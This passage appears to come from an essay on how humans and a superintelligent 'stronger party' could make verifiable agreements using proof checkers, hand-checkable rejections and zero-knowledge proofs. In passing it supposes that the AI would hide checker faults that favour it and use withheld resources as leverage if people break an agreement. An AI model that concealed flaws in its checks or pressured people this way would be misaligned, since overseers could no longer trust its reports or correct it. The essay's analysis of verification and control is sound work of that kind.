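The first worry is that the checker may reject valid proofs, by mistake or by design. The stronger party could rule this out itself by proving that the checker accepts every valid proof up to a stated size. The agreement has to include this size limit because every computer eventually runs out of memory or time.

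A simple logic also helps the stronger party, because it makes a false rejection easy to expose. If a Metamath verifier rejects a proof, it can identify the step that failed, and a person can check that step by hand in about a minute. A rejection by Lean may follow a calculation of billions of steps, which nobody can check by hand. The agreement could require every rejection to identify a specific step, and cancel the rejection if independent people find that step valid.

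This gives the stronger party a legitimate reason to report faults in the checker, though it would naturally report the faults that hurt it and keep quiet about those that could help it. When it reports a fault, it should supply an example that anyone can check by hand, and people should write the repair themselves. Because the repair makes the checker accept more proofs, the rule that allows only additions doesn't cover it, and it needs the same scrutiny as a new checker.

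The stronger party may also worry about revealing secrets, as the nuclear host does. To prove something about its own program, it would ordinarily have to reveal the program. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest combining proof-carrying code with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But most practical zero-knowledge systems depend on certain calculations being too hard for the prover, and people have little basis for assuming they would be too hard for a superintelligence. The two sides would have to agree on how much secrecy the stronger one gives up to be believed. For important promises, the weaker party has good reason to insist on an ordinary proof.

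The stronger party can keep its own copy of the checker, so it will know if people switch to another one, but it can't make them honour the original's verdict. A later government may repudiate an agreement that an earlier one signed, and no proof about a program can rule that out. The stronger party would have to decide whether to trust people based on their record of keeping agreements, how many of them would object to a breach, and what it could withhold in return.
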